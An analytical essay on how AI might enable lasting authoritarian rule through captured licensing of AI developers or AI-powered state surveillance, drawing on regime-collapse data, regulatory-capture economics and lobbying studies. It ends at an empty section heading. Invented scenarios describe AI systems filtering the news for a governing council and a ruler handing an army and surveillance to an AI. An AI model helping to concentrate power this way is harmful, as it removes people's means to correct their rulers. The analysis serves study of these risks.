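# Regulatory Capture and AI Surveillance as Routes to Lasting Authoritarian Rule

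## What authoritarian lock-in means and the two routes to it

Authoritarian lock-in is unaccountable rule that will very likely last a very long time because the usual causes of collapse no longer operate. No government has achieved it. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, the Soviet Communists held power for a little over seventy, and the Kim family has run North Korea since 1948. The idea that a future regime might last much longer rests mainly on artificial intelligence, which might bring lock-in about in two ways.

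In the capture route, a few firms or a ruler control who may build powerful AI. The firms may shape the rules until nobody can compete with them, or the ruler may take over the power to grant permission and use it to pick the builders. In the surveillance route, a state uses AI to watch people and enforce orders without effective legal limits. Concern about capture is a reason to distrust AI regulation, while concern about surveillance is a reason to want more law, so it matters which danger is larger and whether the same safeguards would work against both.

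### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Most political scientists distinguish authoritarian from totalitarian regimes, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. The distinction goes back to a 1964 article by Juan Linz on Franco's Spain, a dictatorship that plainly differed from Stalin's or Hitler's. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* (1996), Linz and Stepan compare the two types on four dimensions.

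| | Authoritarian rule | Totalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Limited in politics, often wide in the economy and in society | Almost none; one official party monopolises power |
| Ideology | A recognisable mentality, but no elaborate doctrine | An elaborate doctrine that promises a reachable utopia |
| Mobilisation | Little, except at certain moments | Constant, through compulsory organisations that the regime creates |
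| Leadership | A leader or small group within vague but fairly predictable bounds; the army and civil service keep some autonomy | No defined bounds, and great unpredictability even for insiders |

Few dictatorships are totalitarian. Linz and Stepan used yearly ratings of 167 countries from 1978 to 1987 and set aside 42 democracies. Only nine of the other 125 countries received the worst possible score every year, which was their rough test for totalitarianism. That left 116 countries classed as authoritarian, a category they concluded was too broad, so they proposed further types. The count also means that a theory of lock-in covering only totalitarian states would miss most of the dictatorships that might try to make themselves permanent.

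Some writing on AI does concentrate on the rare kind. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has an article on "stable totalitarianism", meaning a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia. But lasting rule might not need totalitarian methods. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a future dictator may be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps of the children, who make up the next generation. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would have no reason to spy on anyone. That case is a long way off, if it ever comes, but it is a good reason for "authoritarian lock-in" to cover both columns of the table.

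### Long-lived rule and locked-in rule

A regime's yearly risk of collapse is a better measure of lock-in than its age. This risk is the probability that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during it. A hypothetical regime with a constant yearly risk of 2% has a 0.98^*n* chance of surviving *n* years, which is 36% for fifty years, 24% for seventy, and about two in a billion for a thousand. Out of a hundred such regimes, around twenty-four would reach roughly the age of the Soviet Union without being locked in, so age is a poor sign of lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a constant yearly risk of about 0.07%.

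The definition that MacAskill calls the best he knows is also about the probabilities of future outcomes. It comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) would make extremely stable institutions technically feasible. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and if afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. These probabilities are those that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, with things like the weather still left to chance.

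The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change" (*The Precipice*, 2020, quoted by Finnveden and colleagues). He uses the idea to sort the ways humanity could lose its potential, one of which is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

Ord's test is hard to apply because the result depends on who would make the change. A dictator with a perfectly loyal machine army could restore free elections tomorrow with one order, so at least one person can easily change the system. Yet most people would want to call the system locked in if the dictator will almost certainly never give that order. AI systems make the test even harder to apply, because if engineers build a system to dislike certain changes, it is unclear whether the system has the option of making them. Finnveden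 and colleagues avoid Ord's definition because such questions are so hard to settle. MacAskill objects on similar grounds that describing lock-in as a state nobody can leave misses the central case, where the people in power could change course but won't.

Their alternative also has drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of a people who have thought for a long time and remain open to argument. It is also morally neutral, so a permanent guarantee of human rights would count as lock-in just as a permanent tyranny would. MacAskill notes that nothing specifies how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant", which makes lock-in a matter of degree.

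Under the probabilistic definition, the decisive moment can come well before anyone can see the result. An elected legislature might pass a licensing act, or a ministry might sign a contract for police software, and that could shift the odds twenty years before the dictatorship exists. A regime can also lock itself in gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group might at first secure only enough stability for a few decades, then use that time to secure more. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse starts at 2% and halves every ten years. The chance that the regime ever falls is then only about one in three. A route to lock-in therefore has to keep reducing the risk of collapse, not just help a dictator survive the next crisis.

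The same paper argues only that stability lasting millions of years is feasible, and leaves open whether anyone will bring it about. A single country under the same unaccountable rule for many centuries would be enough to count as authoritarian lock-in, although MacAskill thinks lock-in within one country would last indefinitely only if that country dominated the world or could keep a stable share of power.

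### The capture route

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think that people allege capture far too easily, and they define it strictly. Someone who claims capture should give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. Under this definition, a rule that just happens to profit large firms is not capture. Others define capture more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which appears in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does.

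Capture can make rules tighter or looser. In the older theory, established firms obtain regulation that keeps newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Arguments about AI tend to assume the older kind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, observe that most commentators on AI governance use the word for incumbents who back strict rules, such as licensing, to block new entrants. The policy experts in their 17 interviews had a different worry, and mostly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Corrosive capture is a real problem, but it leaves the field open to rivals, so it is not by itself a way to control who builds AI. (It may well matter to the surveillance route, if the firms that sell to the police are the ones weakening the rules.)

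The capture route starts with licensing, a rule that forbids building or releasing certain AI systems without official permission. Licensing usually targets frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. In the first form, a few firms shape the licence conditions so that only they can meet them. In the second, a ruler takes over the licensing office and gives permission to loyal builders or to a single state project.

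Calling the second form "capture" stretches the term. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry, such as labour unions and activists, can capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the concern to professions that AI threatens, including lawyers and teachers. A head of government is a more unusual case, because the regulator may already answer to that person. The closest precedent in the economics of regulation is a 2002 study by Simeon Djankov and coauthors, which concluded that strict rules on starting a business appear to benefit mainly politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss cite the study as an example of reading too much into aggregate data. The mechanism can be described without that precedent, however, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) includes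 it by listing policy, force and coercion as means of seizing control of AI systems.

Firms that have captured a licensing office start with a technology and a market, but the government still controls the police and can, at least at first, revoke the licence. A ruler, by contrast, already controls the police and then gains the technology.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses an invented scenario to show how the firms' version might happen. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of losing to China, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 only people connected to the council or the big AI companies can use the best models, a situation known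 as exclusive access. The president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict disaster. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and filter the news that everyone else reads. The same scenario would become the ruler's version if the president filled all nine seats.

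The scenario stops in 2035, well short of lasting rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that calling concentrated power permanent disempowerment requires explaining why the available means of correction fail. In the Apex scenario, the explanation would have to be that voters, courts and rival companies all depend on the council's AI for what they know, and continue to do so.

### The surveillance route

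On the surveillance route, the state already has the power to command, and AI makes its commands harder to escape in two ways. One is digital repression, the use of digital tools to monitor, censor, intimidate or punish a government's opponents. The other is automated enforcement, in which machines carry out coercion or administration that soldiers, police officers or officials could otherwise refuse to carry out.

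People often call such surveillance "unregulated", meaning that the law places no effective limits on the state's own use of AI, however strictly it regulates companies. A government that makes every AI developer register its models, submit to audits and pay heavy fines is still on the surveillance route if its security service searches the whole population's messages without a warrant.

The word "effective" also matters, because a review board that never sees the system it reviews is not an effective limit, whatever the constitution says. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across political regimes, lists "symbolic safeguards" among the characteristics of authoritarianism that design and deployment choices can strengthen. The features it identifies as enabling authoritarianism, which include gaps in oversight and the merging of large stores of data, do not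 correspond neatly to regime type or depend on especially advanced or accurate AI.

Another invented case shows how the route might run. After a wave of bombings, an elected government joins its tax, phone, travel and camera records and has AI models rank residents by the threat they seem to pose. A court reviews the programme but receives only summaries. Within a few years the ruling party is using the rankings against strike organisers, and later against its own members who talk to the opposition, and its rivals cannot plan anything in private. Drones and automated checkpoints then replace most of the riot police. This removes the chance of elite defection, in which the officers, officials or party leaders on whom a ruler depends withdraw their support. That chance has often mattered most in a crisis. Finally the leader grows old and hands the army and the surveillance system to an AI with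 instructions to continue the programme, a step that 80,000 Hours considers possible.

That last step assumes that the AI will obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) instead predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they cannot frighten autonomous software into obedience and because automation will leave many citizens idle and resentful. The first reason depends on the claim that developers will fail to align such systems with their owners' wishes. If they do fail, the ruler loses control, but the public does not necessarily gain any.

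### What a fair comparison has to ask

Any comparison of how likely the two routes are has to account for their different starting points. Stead and Hobbs divide extreme concentration of power into three parts: a small group acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result. They place unequal access to AI in the first part and mass surveillance in the second. The capture route is therefore largely about gaining power, while the surveillance route is largely about using power that somebody already has. About half the world's countries are autocracies according to V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, and in those countries the hardest step of the surveillance route is already complete. Few countries have frontier developers for anyone to capture. A comparison that ignored this would make surveillance look more probable simply because it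 starts further along. Published estimates don't show which route is more likely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation, but gives a single figure for all routes.

Lock-in also depends on durability, meaning how far the yearly risk of collapse would fall and whether it would stay low. Past dictatorships fell to foreign enemies, rebellion and failed successions, among other things, and the argument that AI could cause lock-in is that it could remove each of these threats. A route that removes only one produces a stronger dictatorship, but one that can be expected to last about as long as others.

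Ord's definition is still useful for reversibility, which is a separate matter of what it would take to undo the arrangement and who would have to do it. A captured licensing law might last for generations because nobody with influence wants it gone, even though a legislature could quickly repeal it. An automated police state might depend on one ruler's passwords and collapse when that ruler dies, even though the people living under it had no way to end it sooner.

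## How authoritarian regimes have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduced a dataset of the 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Only 54 were left at the end of that period. Anyone who thinks AI could make a dictatorship permanent has to explain why that dictatorship would survive what ended the other 226.

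### What counts as a regime

A regime in this dataset is a set of basic rules, written or not, about which group leaders come from and who can influence the choice of leaders and policies. It can outlast many rulers. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over Egypt and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced the royal court, so one regime ended and another began, although Iran was a dictatorship before and after.

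An authoritarian regime begins when someone takes power without a reasonably fair election, or when an elected government rigs the rules against its rivals. It can also begin with an election, if the army bars popular parties or dictates important policies. It ends if the incumbents lose an election and let the winner take office, if they are removed by force and a different group takes over, or if they change the rules about who can lead.

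Coups are the hardest events to classify. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count a coup as only a change of leader if it replaces one general on the ruling council with another, but as a change of regime if it brings in a group with a different ethnic, religious or regional base. They also treat a dictatorship as continuing until the incumbents lose an election, so they date Ghana's most recent return to democracy to 2000, while many scholars date it to the first multiparty election in 1992. Some regimes therefore last a few years longer in this dataset than they would in others.

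Authoritarian regimes last about twice as long as their leaders. The average dictator lost power after about seven years, and the regime survived about half the time. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy, partly because more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. The median length of an unbroken stretch of dictatorship, whoever is in charge, is 23 years in one other dataset and 28 in another. So a country's people can suffer for generations without free elections, but this is not lock-in, because its regimes keep collapsing.

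### How long regimes lasted

The median authoritarian regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes, in which officers can restrain the dictator, and personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, had a median of eight years. Geddes and colleagues give no separate median for dominant-party regimes, but those regimes and monarchies lasted about as long as a typical unbroken stretch of dictatorship, which suggests more than twenty years.

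Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. If a hundred of each took power on the same day and these rates never changed, 87 military regimes and 98 monarchies would remain after one year. After twenty years, about six military regimes and 67 monarchies would remain.

Across all types of autocracy, 226 regimes collapsed over 4,587 country-years, a yearly risk of just under 5%. If that risk were constant, the median regime would last a little under 14 years, which is very close to the actual median. A regime with an even chance of lasting a thousand years would need a yearly risk about seventy times lower. Even the monarchies' 2% is nearly thirty times too high, and it is based on only 19 monarchies, 12 of which collapsed. On average, no type of regime since the Second World War has come anywhere near lock-in. However, an average can hide a few exceptionally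 secure regimes, which matter most here.

The series stops in 2010, just before the Arab uprisings. By 2014 the uprisings had ended four regimes, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, but only Tunisia had become a democracy, and its president suspended parliament in 2021. Geddes and colleagues described the fate of Syria's dictatorship as undecided. It lasted another ten years, until rebels took Damascus in December 2024.

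### How they fell

The dataset records whether each regime ended through a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency, a foreign invasion, a lost election or a change of rules by insiders. Geddes and colleagues classify the first four as coerced endings and the last two as uncoerced.

Coercion ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes and more than 60% of the party regimes that fell. Military regimes more often gave up power without coercion, perhaps because officers can return to the barracks and continue their careers. Nearly three-quarters of uncoerced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five coerced endings.

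Outright foreign conquest has rarely ended dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues identify only three collapses caused by foreign occupation, in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, although in some other cases foreign troops fought alongside domestic rebels. Most later dictatorships therefore fell differently from Nazi Germany.

Dictators have good reason to fear any of these endings. Of those in office when their regime ended, only 27% escaped death, prison and exile if another autocracy followed, compared with 60% if democracy did. Personalist rulers fare worst, since they rarely leave behind a party or a professional army that could protect them or enforce a promise of immunity. This gives them a strong motive to seek permanent rule.

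### Insiders and crowds

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people they know. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them. His count excludes natural deaths and exits that followed a regime's own procedures, such as a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

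| How the dictator lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, whereas Geddes and her co-authors reserve the word for removals by the military. His coups therefore include the 1964 decision by Soviet party leaders to replace Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev. Geddes and her co-authors record no change of regime that year, because Communist rule continued for another 27 years. The 68% measures the danger to dictators, much of which may not threaten their regimes. A ruler who used AI to spy on colleagues might just stay longer at the head of a regime that would have survived anyway.

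The table probably also understates how much the uprisings depended on insiders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik treats the case as a successful popular uprising, but it might well have failed if the soldiers had kept shooting.

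Some dictators gather so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls them "established autocrats". Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army removed Saddam and an uprising brought down Gaddafi. How a ruler came to power may also make a difference. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell find that leaders who use a strong and loyal coalition to overthrow an entire regime are protected from most threats of forced removal. Dictators can therefore escape the most common threat to their rule, their own allies, without any AI. Established autocrats still faced death, foreign armies and the population, any one of which could end their rule.

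### Successors and richer neighbours

A leader's death is a problem for a regime because someone has to take over. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian rule ended mainly because of this succession problem. He concludes that such regimes were not inherently short-lived and could have lasted much longer.

Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest case. He argues that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition and that Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so without the war Hitler would probably have ruled for life. This slightly understates the opposition, since officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, though Germany was losing the war by then.

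Stalin and Mao avoided that mistake and died in power. Their successors then dismantled much of what they had built. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised the party faithful. Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands and reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life. Caplan thinks the new leaders made these reforms because they were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth. He rejects the explanation that the old systems had become unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

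He thinks they lost their faith mainly because richer and freer countries existed next door. News of the difference leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see it for themselves. A regime can protect its future leaders by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries, falls behind, and may end up so weak that foreigners can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between heirs who have seen too much and an economy that learns too little. (The dilemma would disappear if there were no free countries left, which is why Caplan worries about world government.)

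The evidence for this theory is thin, as Caplan partly admits. He says the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that they amount to about one observation. China also makes the theory harder to apply to authoritarian lock-in. Deng's reforms ended totalitarian rule, but the Communist Party is still in power, and Geddes and colleagues count its whole rule as one regime. A loss of faith at the top can make a dictatorship far less murderous without making it accountable to anyone. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian regimes face only a much weaker form of the dilemma, because many can offer enough prosperity for their people to see the outside world without despair.

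His theory also made him doubt that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The serious danger to the regime came from party members who kept their doubts to themselves, and a camera in every living room would expose few of them. He was more worried about brain scans that could detect such doubts, or medicine that kept the leader alive. In a 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter, he described the great technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

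### How much ageing matters

Anders Sandberg, who studied extreme risks at Oxford, calculated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Finnveden and his co-authors at Forethought compare this estimate with Caplan's argument about succession, which suggests that a dictator who never aged would be much more frightening.

He described the method in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He took the most authoritarian leaders from a database of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as age changes the chance of an event at each moment. Using the model, he estimated that without ageing these leaders would have ruled about a third longer than their actual average of around twelve years. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as rulers get rid of their competitors, and later rises again,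 partly because of age. But relatively few dictators stay in power until they die of natural causes. Most are removed by the people around them, as in Svolik's figures.

The estimate is good evidence that curing ageing would not make the typical dictator's rule permanent, but it is much weaker evidence about exceptional dictators. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator gains four years, or that one in twenty gains eighty and the rest gain nothing. The second pattern would be far worse for lock-in, and there is some reason to expect something like it. A general who will be overthrown in a coup after five years gains nothing from a cure for ageing, while Stalin or Mao, whom nobody could remove, might have gained decades.

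Ageing may also matter more now than it did for much of the period the data cover. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Medical progress is one of the explanations Nyrup examines. If more rulers avoid being ousted by their colleagues for long enough to grow old, more of them would benefit from a way to prevent ageing.

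Sandberg's estimate and Caplan's argument also differ in subject, so both could be right. Sandberg measured how long leaders stay in office, whereas Caplan was asking what their successors believe.

### The Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea

The Soviet Union fits Caplan's account best. Between November 1982 and March 1985 three elderly leaders died in office, and the party had almost run out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. It chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. He lost control of his moderate reforms, the satellite governments fell in 1989, and the union broke up in 1991. Ageing weakened the regime by depleting a whole generation of officials, which an estimate of individual dictators' tenures would not show.

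Caplan thinks the Politburo, the party's top committee, could have prevented this by considering only hardliners. That might have worked, but the Politburo would have had to choose correctly every time. Power passed from one dominant Soviet leader to another six times between Lenin and Gorbachev. If each handover carried a 10% chance of producing someone who would undo the system, the chance of at least one such leader in six was 47%. The choice of a reformer is also hard to separate from the stagnation that made reform attractive. That stagnation looked worse because the West was richer, so this objection does not undermine Caplan's point about rival states.

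East Germany is the strongest counterexample to the idea that surveillance alone can save a regime. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest informer networks in history. Soviet tanks had saved the state by crushing an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Gorbachev made it clear that they would not do so again. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, past a large force of police and troops who never received the order to attack. Nine days later the Politburo removed the party leader, Erich Honecker. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, the Communists lost a free election in March 1990, and in October the country joined West Germany.

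The Stasi had informers in the dissident groups and knew a good deal about their plans. But East Germany's leaders had no foreign army to rescue them and were unwilling to order their own to carry out a massacre. A richer neighbour, the loss of a protector, a mass movement, a split in the leadership and finally an election all contributed to the collapse. Suppressing only the mass movement would still have left a bankrupt state beside a rich one that offered East Germans citizenship.

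North Korea also sits beside a richer half of the same nation, and its regime has survived. Geddes and colleagues count sixteen communist regimes in power in 1988, of which five, including North Korea's, survived the crisis. Power passed from Kim Il-sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson, Kim Jong-un, in 2011. Heirs in a family succession may not be competent, but they can expect to lose everything, possibly including their lives, if the system falls. Kim Jong-un had his powerful uncle executed in 2013, which presumably discouraged others from offering an alternative to his rule.

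Isolation has helped keep North Koreans from seeing how people live in South Korea, but it can't fully explain the regime's survival. Albania was isolated too, and its Communists lost power in the early 1990s. North Korea also benefited from China's support, which continued after the Soviet Union's stopped, and its 2006 nuclear test made it much more dangerous for foreign powers to remove the regime. Caplan expected a hermit state to fall too far behind to defend itself, but he also observed that totalitarian methods work well for goals that a state can reach by pouring in resources, such as Stalin's atomic bomb.

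The North Korean regime had lasted 78 years by 2026, but its age alone is weak evidence that it is unusually durable. If all 280 regimes in the dataset had faced a constant yearly risk of ending of just under 5%, about five would have lasted that long by chance. The regime's two smooth successions, with a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people between them, are more worrying. They suggest that a regime can greatly reduce the risks of succession and revolt with old-fashioned methods, as long as a powerful neighbour prefers it to stay in power.

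## How rules on who may build AI can be captured

The capture route would begin in an ordinary democracy, with a rule that most voters probably wanted. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* summarizes the usual account. People become alarmed about AI and lawmakers decide to regulate it, but they lack the expertise to write the rules, so they turn to the companies that build the technology. Those companies tend to recommend what they already do or can easily afford, such as large testing teams, outside audits and expensive security. A new firm has to pay for these before it earns anything, so fewer firms try. Eventually only a handful can legally build the most capable systems.

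Nobody in this sequence has to act in bad faith. A company that spends months testing its models may sincerely think that everyone should, and it may be right. But a former congressional staffer described a more calculating version to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company persuades lawmakers to require its existing practices by law. The company avoids new compliance spending, while its competitors have to change their practices.

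The sequence can also stop at any point. Public alarm may fade before a law passes, a government may hire its own engineers, or lawmakers may exempt small developers. Even if the sequence runs to the end, it only produces control over a technology, which may not give anyone lasting control over a country.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of their main aims is to control the entry of rivals. He thought firms usually prefer this to a subsidy because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

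Firms tend to win fights over regulation because the gains go to a few of them while the costs are spread across everyone else. Suppose three AI companies split a market of 100 million customers equally, and a licensing rule lets them charge each customer an extra $3 a year. Each company gains $100 million a year and has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists to keep the rule. Each customer loses $3, which is hardly worth the time it takes to learn about the rule. The firms that would have entered the market may lose the most, but many of them don't exist yet, so they can't lobby.

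As evidence, Stigler used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier ones. So did states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks.

AI fits Stigler's theory only in part, because some of the losers from a strict licence would be rich and well organised. Chip makers want more customers, and venture capital firms want to invest in start-ups. Wei and colleagues mention that one such firm, Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". When both sides have this much at stake, the theory does not predict which will win.

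Stigler also left open how much an industry could get. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman answered this with a model in which a regulator picks the price that wins the most political support, *M*(*p*, π). Support falls as the price *p* rises, because customers object, and it rises with the firms' profit π, because firms reward their friends. At the regulator's best price, a slightly higher price would lose exactly as much support among customers as the extra profit would gain:

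*M*ₚ + *M*_π · dπ/d*p* = 0

The first term is negative and *M*_π is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at this point. At the monopoly price, profit has stopped rising, so a small price cut would please customers while barely reducing the firms' profit. A regulator would therefore always set the price below the monopoly price.

In a hypothetical market, a service costs $20 to provide, and 100 − *p* people buy it at price *p*. Competition would bring the price down to $20, while a monopolist would charge $60. If a dollar of profit wins the regulator one and a half times as much support as a dollar of benefit to customers, the price that wins the regulator the most support is $40. If a dollar of profit wins three times as much, that price is $52. As profit counts for more, the price gets closer to the monopoly price but never reaches it.

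A regulator who licenses AI developers would face a similar choice about how many to admit. Peltzman's model suggests that a regulator who needs votes would let in a few rivals, since shutting them all out would anger customers for little extra profit. This limit on capture depends entirely on the public's ability to withdraw its support. A ruler who has taken over the licensing office and no longer needs that support could ignore the limit, which makes capture by a ruler more dangerous than capture by firms.

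### The Civil Aeronautics Board

US airline regulation is an extreme example of regulatory capture. In 1938 Congress, with the airlines' support, created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board and gave it power over fares, routes and entry. A company that wanted to fly between states had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. Sixteen large carriers, known as trunk airlines, received permission automatically because they were already flying. The Board did not admit another trunk airline for forty years. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the industry and granted none, while mergers reduced the original sixteen to ten.

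Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) uses the Board's record as a warning about AI. But the Board no longer exists, and how it ended is at least as relevant to lock-in as its record.

The Board's authority did not cover flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas could therefore operate without its permission, and they charged about half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. Economists publicised the difference, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on it in 1975. United, the largest airline, came to support deregulation. President Carter then put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the Board, and Kahn began letting airlines cut fares and open new routes. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

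The airlines also had less to defend by then. The Board kept fares high but did not limit the number of flights, so airlines competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and their planes flew about half empty. These extra costs used up much of the gain from high fares. Peltzman later argued that deregulation tends to come when the gains from regulation have dwindled in this way. If that is right, a captured AI licensing rule would be harder to repeal while it remained very profitable.

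Capture lasted four decades but ended because voters had a cheaper airline for comparison and could elect people who wanted to end it. A captured AI regulator could face the same kind of comparison if good models remained available from abroad or from developers outside its control. But unlike the airlines, which had no control over what senators read about them, the companies in the Apex scenario ran the systems that advised the government and filtered the news.

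### What companies lobby for

The best evidence on how AI companies try to influence policy comes from interviews and news reports. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 40- to 60-minute online interviews with US, British and EU policy experts, excluding anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and then said which mattered most.

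| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only what helps | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to their executives and engineers | 7 |
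| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

These numbers are counts of the interviews that raised each channel as important, not measures of how much each one changes policy, and the list probably prompted some answers. It is still striking that more interviews raised agenda-setting than lobbying. Some of the experts interviewed feared, for example, that the voluntary safety policies companies publish would become the starting point for regulation. That is the third step of the capture sequence, in which officials with little expertise of their own adopt the industry's account of good practice.

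Despite their worries about weak rules, most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set that researchers had collected because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people independently checked each article against a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and settled disagreements by discussion.

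The articles contained 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common type was evading the law, for example by ignoring copyright or privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

The gap between those two figures suggests that the counts depend heavily on which articles a study includes. The coding was also difficult. Before discussion, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. And the list is much broader than Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, since it includes breaking copyright law, which does not necessarily change any policy. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not try to measure how much capture occurs.

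Their results on the arguments that accompany capture are more useful here. The team found such arguments in 49 articles and grouped them under eleven headings. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the eleven is an argument for making it harder to enter the market.

Heavy lobbying by AI companies does not show that regulation concentrates power, because capture may well produce weak rules as often as strict ones. Both studies support this reply to people who think every AI regulation favors large companies. A company that spends money to weaken a rule probably finds the rule burdensome. Small companies also lobby to weaken rules. For example, Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the start-up Mistral, lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have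 covered Mistral.

Neither study measured how often lobbying succeeds, so we don't know the real proportion of weak and strict rules. Even if most lobbying is for weaker rules, a particular licensing scheme could still shut out newcomers.

### The case against licensing

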